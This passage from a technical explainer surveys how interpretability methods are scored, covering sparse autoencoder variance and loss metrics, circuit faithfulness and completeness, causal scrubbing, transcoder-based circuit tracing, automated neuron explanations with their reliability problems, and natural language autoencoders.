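A developer that has trained smaller models in the same series can also find C_eq without the formula, by plotting their losses against compute and reading off the compute at L_spliced. Smaller models are enough because C_eq is less than C whenever the splice raises the loss. This works well if some of those models have losses near L_spliced. If the SAE is so poor that the spliced model has a higher loss than every model in the series, the score becomes an extrapolation.

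In either case, the smaller models need the same tokenizer, the same kind of training data and the same test text as the subject model. The passages should also be of similar length, because models predict better when they have more preceding text. Losses on the 64-token passages that Gao and colleagues used therefore shouldn't be compared with a curve fitted to long documents. Meeting these requirements takes a lot of compute, and the score may be impossible to calculate properly for a model released without smaller versions.

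A spliced GPT-4 that scores 10% has the same average loss as a smaller model trained with a tenth of the compute, but the two may not behave alike. The spliced model could keep some abilities that the smaller model never acquired and lose others that the smaller model has. Only tests of those particular abilities would show whether the models differ in this way.

### Why variance and loss can disagree

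For SAEs of one design, squared error and loss usually move together. Gao and colleagues found that the loss increase and the KL divergence both followed a power law in the squared error when they held L0 fixed and changed only the dictionary width. In Bussmann and Leask's series of SAEs for GPT-2 small, the width rose from 768 to 98,304 while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Over that range, the squared error fell by 58% and the unrecovered loss, measured against mean ablation, fell by 76%.

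The relationship doesn't hold across SAE designs. At the same squared error and L0, Gao and colleagues' SAEs, which keep the k largest latents, harmed the model's predictions less than other types did. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that the power law also failed to hold when they changed k in a trained SAE at test time.

This is because the later layers respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. For a small error e at one token, the KL divergence in the next-token prediction is approximately ½·eᵀFe, where F is a matrix measuring the output's sensitivity to each direction. Squared error is eᵀe, which weights every direction equally. An error with a squared length of 1 would produce a KL divergence of about 0.01 along a direction with sensitivity 0.02, and about 1 along a direction with sensitivity 2.

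The share of variance explained and loss-based scores may move in opposite directions as models get larger. The 2026 research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports that, in the middle layers and with the number of active latents held fixed, larger models had a higher share of variance explained, but their performance fell more when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. It attributes the higher share to changes in the variance of the activations, which is the denominator of the score, and recommends using loss-based scores to decide whether an SAE is acceptable. The log is one person's work and does not claim to have fitted a scaling law.

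### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported what seemed to be a deeper fault in SAEs. He replaced the SAE's reconstruction error for each activation in GPT-2 small with a random error of the same length. In the residual stream, the SAE's own errors changed the model's predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random ones, measured by KL divergence. He called the SAE's errors pathological because they seemed to systematically affect the parts of each activation that the model uses.

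The comparison depends on what counts as a random error. Gurnee's errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose an activation has 768 entries, but it varies in only 100 directions, and only those directions affect the output. A random error would have about 13% (100/768) of its squared length in those directions. An SAE's error is a leftover part of a real activation, so nearly all of it would lie in them. The SAE's error would therefore do almost eight times as much damage as a random error of the same size, just because it resembles an activation.

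A follow-up by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel at Apollo Research used random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved each real activation towards one of them. This fixed one problem but introduced another, because moving an activation towards another partly erases the original, which harms the model's predictions more than adding something unrelated.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed this flaw by adding the difference between two random activations, neither of them the original, scaled to the length of the SAE's error. They tested this on about 2 million tokens. When the errors could point in any direction, they reproduced Gurnee's result. With the new baseline, the gap at layer 6 almost disappeared for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Differences between two real activations gave much the same result as differences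 between two artificial ones. At other layers the match was less close, and they couldn't explain why.

Engels and colleagues had similar trouble when they tested a method for analysing SAE errors on artificial activations built from 100,000 random vectors. The method failed even without added noise, although it had worked on more realistic artificial data.

Gurnee's measurement has therefore held up better than his interpretation of it. The evidence comes from one small model, and the variation between layers remains unexplained, so some SAEs may still make unusually harmful errors. But most of the original gap probably reflects a baseline that was too mild. Either way, a variance score is an incomplete guide to the effect on the model's predictions, which can differ several-fold between two errors of equal size.

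### Training on the model's output

If loss is the better measure, an obvious step is to train the SAE on it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. At each training step they replaced the activation with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the model, and adjusted only the SAE to reduce the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. A penalty kept most latents at zero, as in ordinary training, but the objective had no term for reconstructing the activation.

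At the same L0, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss by less than 45% as much as ordinary ones. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAEs more latents or twice as much data didn't close the gap. Braun and colleagues then selected three SAEs with similar loss increases for closer study:

| Training objective | L0 | Latents in use | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
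| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and the later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end one to preserve the same performance. Presumably it used many of them to reconstruct parts of the activation that hardly affect the output.

Splicing in the end-to-end SAE moved the activations at every later layer much further from the intact model's than splicing in the ordinary SAE did. The loss doesn't measure this weakness. The spliced model made similar predictions from different internal states, and may have computed them in a different way. An accurate interpretation of those states could therefore be wrong about the original model.

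The third objective in the table addresses this by adding the squared error at all later layers. It kept nearly all of the gain in L0, and its activations in the last few layers were about as close to the original as the ordinary SAE's. Anyone who trains on the output should therefore report the error at later layers alongside the loss.

Braun and colleagues anticipated the objection that a measure stops being informative once it becomes the training target. They replied that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so optimising for this is legitimate. This is a good reason to train on the loss but a weaker reason to trust the resulting score, because their measurements at later layers show that an SAE can match the model's output through different computations.

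Lee and Heimersheim found further signs of this when they lengthened the errors of each type of SAE. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence rose much as it did for random differences between activations. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose sharply. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82. They were also surprised to find that the directions of the end-to-end SAEs' latents had no more influence on the output than those of ordinary SAEs. In a longer write-up, also titled *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), they suggest that purely end-to-end SAEs lower the KL divergence by using parts of the activation space that real activations rarely occupy. They are less sure whether this applies to SAEs that also match the later activations, and caution that comparing the types at equal L0 may be unfair.

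Another way to lower the loss is to change the language model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adapts the model to work with an SAE and compares the results with end-to-end training. Adaptation can make the combination more useful, but a small loss increase afterward shows only that the SAE accounts for the adapted model, not how much of the original model it explained. A report should therefore also give the loss with the original weights.

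Like a perfect variance score, a loss increase of exactly zero doesn't guarantee that the latents correspond to directions the model uses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for the simple case in which every activation lies along a single direction. For example, two latents with directions (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995) can reconstruct the activation (1, 0) perfectly. If each has a strength of 5, their second entries cancel and they sum to (1, 0), so splicing in the reconstruction doesn't change the loss. Yet both latents are nearly at right angles to the only direction in the data. In three or more dimensions, there are infinitely many such sets of latents, and the active latents in two of these sets can point in almost entirely unrelated directions.

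## Measuring how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces

Variance and loss scores usually describe one layer on all kinds of text, whereas a circuit spans the full depth of a model but accounts for only one narrow behaviour. To define a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, usually MLPs and attention heads (the units that move information between tokens). Each component reads the sum of what earlier components added to the residual stream, so an edge connects it to each of them. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges.

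### From a task to a percentage

The usual test has five steps.

1. Choose a task with a clear right answer and write prompts for it, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".
2. Choose a metric. A common one is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the metric here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
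3. Run the intact model and record the average metric, M.
4. Run it again with everything outside the circuit ablated, and record the average, C.
5. Ablate the circuit as well, and record the average, A.

The score is then:

**faithfulness = (C − A) ÷ (M − A)**

Many researchers skip the last step and set A to zero, assuming that a fully ablated model prefers neither name. That assumption is wrong if the ablation inserts activations from prompts with the opposite answer, because A is then negative. With M = 3, C = 1.8 and A = −3, the score is 80%, but setting A to zero gives 60%.

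A score can also exceed 100%, which means that the circuit is missing something that works against the right answer. Suppose M is 3, so the model gives "Mary" about 20 times the probability of "John". One group of heads contributes 2.5 to this difference, a second contributes 1.1, and a third contributes −0.6 because it suppresses names that have already appeared. If ablated heads contribute nothing, a circuit containing only the first group scores 83%. Adding the second group raises the score to 120%, and adding the third brings it back to 100%. A score of 120% is no better than a score of 80%, because both are 20 points away from matching the full model.

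An average score of 100% can hide large errors in both directions, such as 160% on one prompt and 40% on another. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found this problem in the best-known circuit, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small for the two-name task (indirect object identification). On a few individual prompts, the score reached tens of thousands of percent.

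Such extreme scores occur when the intact model's logits for the two names are nearly equal, which makes the denominator tiny. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the intact model's average gives 85%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages (75% and 500%) gives 288%. Dividing the averages is safer, for the same reason that total error over total variance is safer than an average of per-token ratios. Papers should still report the spread across prompts alongside the result.

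### Faithful but incomplete

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour by itself, and complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task. The whole network trivially meets both criteria, so researchers also want circuits to be small.

A faithful circuit can be incomplete when a model has redundant components. Suppose two heads both detect the repeated name, and the later layers need only one of them. A circuit that includes the first head but not the second scores 100% on faithfulness. But switching off the first head would not remove the behaviour, because the second would still supply the information.

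To test completeness, Wang and colleagues switched off the same components in the circuit and in the full model, and compared the results. In the example, switching off the first head breaks the circuit but not the model, which shows that the circuit is missing something. A thorough test would repeat this for every subset of the circuit, and a circuit of 20 heads has about a million subsets. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) say in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that researchers seldom use the test because it is complex and takes a lot of computation, and that no definitive alternative has emerged. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes testing similar criteria statistically, without searching through possible circuits.

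The way researchers search for a circuit also affects what they miss. If they corrupt one component at a time, neither of the two heads seems to matter, because the other compensates. If they start from a corrupted prompt and restore one component at a time, they find both heads but miss any pair of components that only work together, because restoring just one has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the first arrangement an OR gate and the second an AND gate, and combines both kinds of search to find circuits that are complete as well as faithful.

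### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference. They ablated nodes by replacing each activation with its average over similar prompts that contained three different names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
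| Insert activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly for edges |
| Ablate at all token positions, ignoring those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating a node changes what every later component reads from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component reads. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions was the closest test of their claim. The circuit's median score on that test was well over 100%.

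Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. It is therefore rarely safe to compare two published faithfulness scores, even for the same model.

Some of these differences are legitimate, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the correct circuit must include the edge. If the ablation instead inserts activations from another prompt, the positions stay the same and the circuit can omit the edge. An earlier study had concluded that three automatic search methods failed to find the correct circuit, but it compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit,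 although the methods were based on inserting activations from other prompts. One method already ablated edges, and Miller and colleagues adapted the other two to do the same. When they compared the results with the circuit for the matching ablation, all three methods had found it perfectly.

The ablation also determines the baseline. In a task about which of three sports a player is known for, Miller and colleagues found that replacing all activations with averages reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing them with activations from a player of a different sport reduced it to 0%, because the model then named the wrong sport. If the intact model were always right, a circuit with 50% accuracy would score 25% against the first baseline and 50% against the second.

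### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests claims about which components matter, but not about what each one does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests both by resampling everything that is irrelevant under a hypothesis.

For example, suppose the hypothesis is that a node encodes only whether a number is even. On a prompt containing 4, researchers replace the node's activation with its activation on a random prompt containing another even number, such as 38. If the hypothesis is right, the model's output should stay the same on average. For a node that supposedly plays no part in the task, the replacement can come from any prompt. Researchers make all these replacements at once, using a separate random prompt for each path through the network.

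The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* measures a hypothesis by the percentage of loss recovered. This resembles the score for a spliced-in SAE, but 0% is the loss when the model's output comes from a random prompt. As with other scores that use a poor baseline, this can make a hypothesis look better than it is. Suppose a confident yes-or-no classifier has a loss of 0.05, which rises to 4 with random prompts and to 1.2 under the hypothesis. The hypothesis recovers 71% of the loss, even though giving each answer a 50% probability would result in a lower loss of 0.69.

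Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis either. Resampling may improve some outputs and worsen others, leaving the average unchanged. Two hypotheses can also describe the same input-output mapping at different levels of detail, and the more specific one doesn't score higher.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider the full test often intractable. Many studies therefore use mean ablation, although some of the researchers who use it regard it as a stopgap.

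### Replacing every MLP at once

Heads and whole MLPs are coarse units, since one MLP may do many unrelated things. Researchers would prefer circuits made of interpretable latents, but an SAE describes an activation without showing how the model computed it. A transcoder is a similar network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output using a few active latents, so it can replace the MLP in a circuit.

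In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. The error was larger for the more capable model despite the additional latents, but the two models also differed in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

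Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

Small errors compound when many layers are replaced. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs. If each replacement independently preserved the right prediction 96% of the time, all 17 would preserve it 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷). Real errors aren't independent, and they can grow, because each one gives the next layer an input unlike those its transcoder was trained on. A high score for a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the model would still predict well with every layer replaced.

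To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem by adding each layer's error back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine the tokens each head reads from. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, so matching that output no longer shows that the latents explain it. The unexplained part appears in the graph as error nodes, which influence later nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

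### Scoring a graph that contains errors

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much this graph depends on error nodes. They first take the absolute strength of every edge and scale these strengths so that those entering each node sum to 1. The completeness score is the share of these inputs that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on inputs to nodes that strongly influence the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without reaching an error node.

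The replacement score is stricter than completeness because it counts a path only if the path contains no error nodes. Suppose every node receives 80% of its input from latents or tokens and 20% from error nodes. Completeness is then 80% for paths of any length, but the replacement score is 80% for paths of one step, 64% for two and 51% for three.

This explains a result for one example prompt, on which Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with ordinary transcoders trained separately on each layer, using 10 million latents in both cases:

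| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two kinds of transcoder have nearly the same completeness, but the cross-layer paths are shorter. On another example prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. Most of the gain in replacement score therefore seems to come from having fewer steps at which an error can enter.

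Even a graph for one short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. Pruned nodes count as errors, which lowers the completeness score. For a prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Neither score covers attention patterns, because the local replacement model takes them as given. A graph can therefore have few error nodes and still omit the most important step. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Graphs for multiple-choice questions similarly don't show how the model selected the right option.

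The replacement model may also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing activations in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged considerably over further layers. Wider dictionaries had lower reconstruction error and better graph scores, but they matched the direction of the original model's effects slightly less well and the size much less well. Better results on the two graph scores are therefore not enough to show that a wider dictionary describes the original model's mechanism better.

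Researchers at several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method, in joint work published by Neuronpedia.

### Circuits in small and large models

Researchers can usually bring a circuit's score closer to 100% by adding components. To compare models, they therefore have to compare circuit sizes at the same score, or scores at the same circuit size.

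Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks, including the one with the two names. For each model and task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Because they fixed this threshold, their results show how many components it takes to reach 80%, but not whether the explained share falls with size.

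Circuits needed more nodes in larger models, with a correlation between model size and node count of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. But larger models also have more heads and MLPs to choose from, so the circuit may not make up a larger share of the model. Tigges and colleagues also averaged the node counts over all of training, including early stages when, they say, the circuits mean little.

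More encouragingly, Tigges and colleagues found that in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, largely the same types of heads performed the task with the two names, in the same order. An explanation found in a small model may therefore be useful for a larger one, even if the larger circuit has more parts. However, nearly all the models performed these tasks equally well, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

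*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla was right 68% of the time, but versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters did no better than guessing among the four letters, so there was no smaller model's circuit to compare with Chinchilla's.

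Lieberum and colleagues found that 32 of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs, less than 1% of these components, accounted for 80% of the direct positive contributions to the correct answer letter. They ran the model on one question and replaced these 45 components' activations with those from a second question that had a different answer. This recovered most of the loss and accuracy for the second question.

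The result shows that the search methods work on a large model, but it covers less than a full circuit would. The 45 components mainly perform the last step, and the test didn't require the circuit to compute the answer because the inserted activations already contained it. The 80% also leaves out components that make the right letter less likely. Lieberum and colleagues suggested that the most important heads "find the nth item in the list", but this description held only partly. With random letters in place of A, B, C and D, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

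In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to give models simpler circuits by forcing most of their weights to zero during training, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right type of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training text.

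At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the model depended on its components.

When Gao, Rajaram and colleagues increased the total number of weights in their models but kept the number of non-zero ones fixed, the models predicted text better and their circuits became smaller, and so easier to explain. This doesn't imply that ordinary models become easier to explain as they grow, because all their weights can be non-zero. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult.

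These circuits are small enough to check by hand. One model determines whether to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This suggests that a long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake, which happened in both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a high faithfulness score on the original prompts.

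Even a circuit that fully accounts for a task may leave much of its components' activity unexplained. The main components of the circuit for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit uses only 9. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore tries to explain single weights without limiting the explanation to one task. It reports such explanations for a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense models.

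The choice of metric can also make a model look simpler than it is. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) looked for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. In various language models, a small subgraph, mostly of early-layer nodes, was enough to reproduce the most probable next tokens. A metric based only on those tokens, such as whether the top prediction matches, could therefore give a small circuit a high score even if the circuit reproduces the rest of the output poorly.

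## Measuring how well written explanations predict activity

A circuit shows which components produce a behaviour, but not what each component responds to. The usual method for finding this out is to write a short description of each unit (a neuron or an SAE latent) and test how well it predicts the unit's activity on new text. Large models have too many units to do this by hand, so language models now write most of the descriptions and make most of the predictions.

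### Explain, simulate and score

The original version of this procedure comes from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the method, which has three steps:

1. **Explain.** Run 50,000 text excerpts through the subject model and find the 20 that activate the neuron most. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the neuron's activations, and ask for a short description.
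2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the description and a text, but not the real activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation at each token.
3. **Score.** Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If aₙ is the real activation at token n, sₙ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their averages, then:

**score = Σₙ(aₙ − ā)(sₙ − s̄) ÷ √(Σₙ(aₙ − ā)² × Σₙ(sₙ − s̄)²)**

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. GPT-4 only has to get the relative sizes right, because scale doesn't affect the score. Squaring the score gives the share of the neuron's variance that the simulation explains after the best possible rescaling and shift, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance and a score of 0.3 to 9%.

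Bills and colleagues also defined a score based on the model's output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The score compares this with the change from replacing the neuron's activations with their mean:

**ablation score = 1 − (divergence with simulated activations ÷ divergence with the mean)**

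This is an explained fraction with mean ablation as its baseline. Measuring it takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most scores were low. According to OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons, and over 1,000 of the descriptions (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance.

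Because single neurons often mix unrelated concepts, Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to describe. They alternated between describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the description better, which raised the average score to 0.718. This shows that the layer contains directions with good short descriptions, but not how much of the layer's activity they account for, because the search selected them for their scores.

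### Lower scores in larger models

Bills and colleagues also applied the procedure to subject models of different sizes, and scores fell steeply as the models grew. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Scores also fell with depth within a model, so a larger model could have a lower average just because it has more layers.

A neuron can score low because it has no accurate short description, because the explainer missed an accurate one, or because the simulator misapplied the explanation. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and that scores rose with the capability of the explainer. The 2023 result therefore shows that GPT-4's descriptions predicted neurons less well in larger models, but it is weaker evidence that larger models are inherently harder to explain, particularly since many researchers now describe SAE latents instead of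 neurons.

### Descriptions that are too broad

Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that GPT-4's explanations were too broad. A simplified example shows how the procedure can reward broad explanations. Suppose a neuron fires on the word "stop" only after "don't", its top 20 excerpts all contain "don't stop", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the word stop". The excerpts don't contradict this description because none contains a "stop" on which the neuron doesn't fire.

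A description that is too broad can also score well if the scoring text contains no counterexamples. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of text may contain few or no examples of a neuron's activity. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", but is described as firing on every "stop". If the random excerpts don't contain "stop", this description predicts every activation correctly and scores 1, the same as the accurate one. On ordinary text, it would also wrongly predict activity at "bus stop" and "stop it". If nine in ten occurrences of "stop" have no "don't" before them, its correlation over all text would be about 0.32.

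OpenAI raised its explanations' scores by having GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to each explanation, then revise the explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions more strictly, by checking whether a neuron activated on every text that refers to the stated concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates on this test. The paper also intervened on the neurons to check whether they carried the concept in the model's computation, and found little or no evidence that they did.

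### Detection, fuzzing and generation

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a value for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two cheaper tests, which ask a language model only for yes-or-no judgements:

- **Detection** presents whole passages and asks whether the unit is active in each.
- **Fuzzing** presents passages with some tokens marked and asks whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

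Researchers often report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the model's accuracy on active cases and its accuracy on inactive cases.

Neither test necessarily corrects the bias towards broad descriptions. If the inactive passages in a detection test are chosen at random, the description "the word stop" gets a perfect score for the "don't stop" neuron, as it did in simulation. The test would be harder if the inactive passages resembled the active ones.

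Generation scoring avoids this problem by having a model write new text that fits the description and checking whether the unit fires on it. A model given only the description "the word stop" would write many sentences on which the "don't stop" neuron doesn't fire.

In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) compare two labels for one SAE latent, an example they chose for its contrast. The latent shared the first label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", with 50 others, and only 2% of the texts written from that label activated it. All of the texts written from the second label, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", activated it.

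Detection and generation can also rank methods differently. Pepper and colleagues compared several ways of labelling the latents of one set of SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. The labels from one method had a detection score of 0.722 and activated their latents in 44.6% of generated texts. Those from another had a lower detection score, 0.677, but a higher generation score, 47.6%. (They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of active passages found with the share of positive answers that were right.)

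### How much of a score comes from the procedure

A description's score depends on the text, the examples and the language models used to produce it, as well as on the unit. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much each of these matters. They scored latents from SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. In separate experiments, they changed one of the following:

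- the text corpus (general web text from the Pile or C4, Wikipedia, or computer code);
- the random sample of examples on which the latent fires;
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording of the explanation, by paraphrasing it;
- the architecture of the SAE (three designs).

They measure reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent gets the same score in every run, while 0 means a latent's score in one run doesn't predict how it will compare with other latents in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. They treat values under 0.5 as poor.

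Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, the study used a purity score, which measures whether a latent's strongest activations occur on text that fits its description. Each cell gives the reliability for Pythia-160M first, then Apertus-8B.

| What changed between runs | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
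| Sample of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changed its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the scores depend on its meaning. But drawing a different sample of examples from the same corpus changed the ranking of the latents almost completely. The ten latents with the best simulation, detection or purity scores in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would, or less.

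Some variation between corpora is legitimate, because a latent for legal vocabulary may rarely activate on computer code. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, and differences in content can hardly explain that, since both consist of general web text.

The SAE's architecture mattered much less, although such scores are often used to compare architectures. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the sample of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the architecture for less than 7%. On Apertus-8B, the architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

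These shares describe the scores of individual latents, and averages are more stable. If the errors are independent, averaging over 250 latents makes the random error about 16 times smaller. But averaging doesn't remove a shift that affects all latents in the same direction. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora, while the average detection score ranged from 0.66 to 0.69. A difference of 0.1 between two models' simulation scores could therefore come from differences in the text alone.

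Average scores are also hard to compare between models because they can cover different shares of each model's latents. To get about 250 active latents in each experiment, van der Ben and colleagues had to sample 300 candidates from Pythia-160M's SAE but 2,000 from Apertus-8B's. The average would cover about five-sixths of the candidates for the smaller model but only an eighth for the larger one. If rarely active latents are harder to describe, leaving them out would make the larger model look easier to explain than it is. Comparisons between models should therefore report the share of latents scored along with the average.

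The study was not designed to compare the two models. It used one layer of each and only Gemini Flash for scoring, so it may also have missed some sources of variation. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several samples of examples before interpreting a difference, and reporting the corpus, the sampling method, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. The explanations stayed similar from run to run even when the scores changed a lot, so checking their similarity isn't enough.

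### Natural language autoencoders

The methods so far describe one unit at a time, but natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation, so they can be scored by the share of variance they explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic build each one from two copies of the subject model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and generates a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, takes only this description as input and outputs an activation. It consists of the model's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map.

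Training has two stages.

1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the pair typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance.
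2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. Descriptions that lead to a smaller squared error earn a higher reward, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write similar ones. At the same time, the reconstructor trains to reduce its own error. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point, which helps to keep the text readable.

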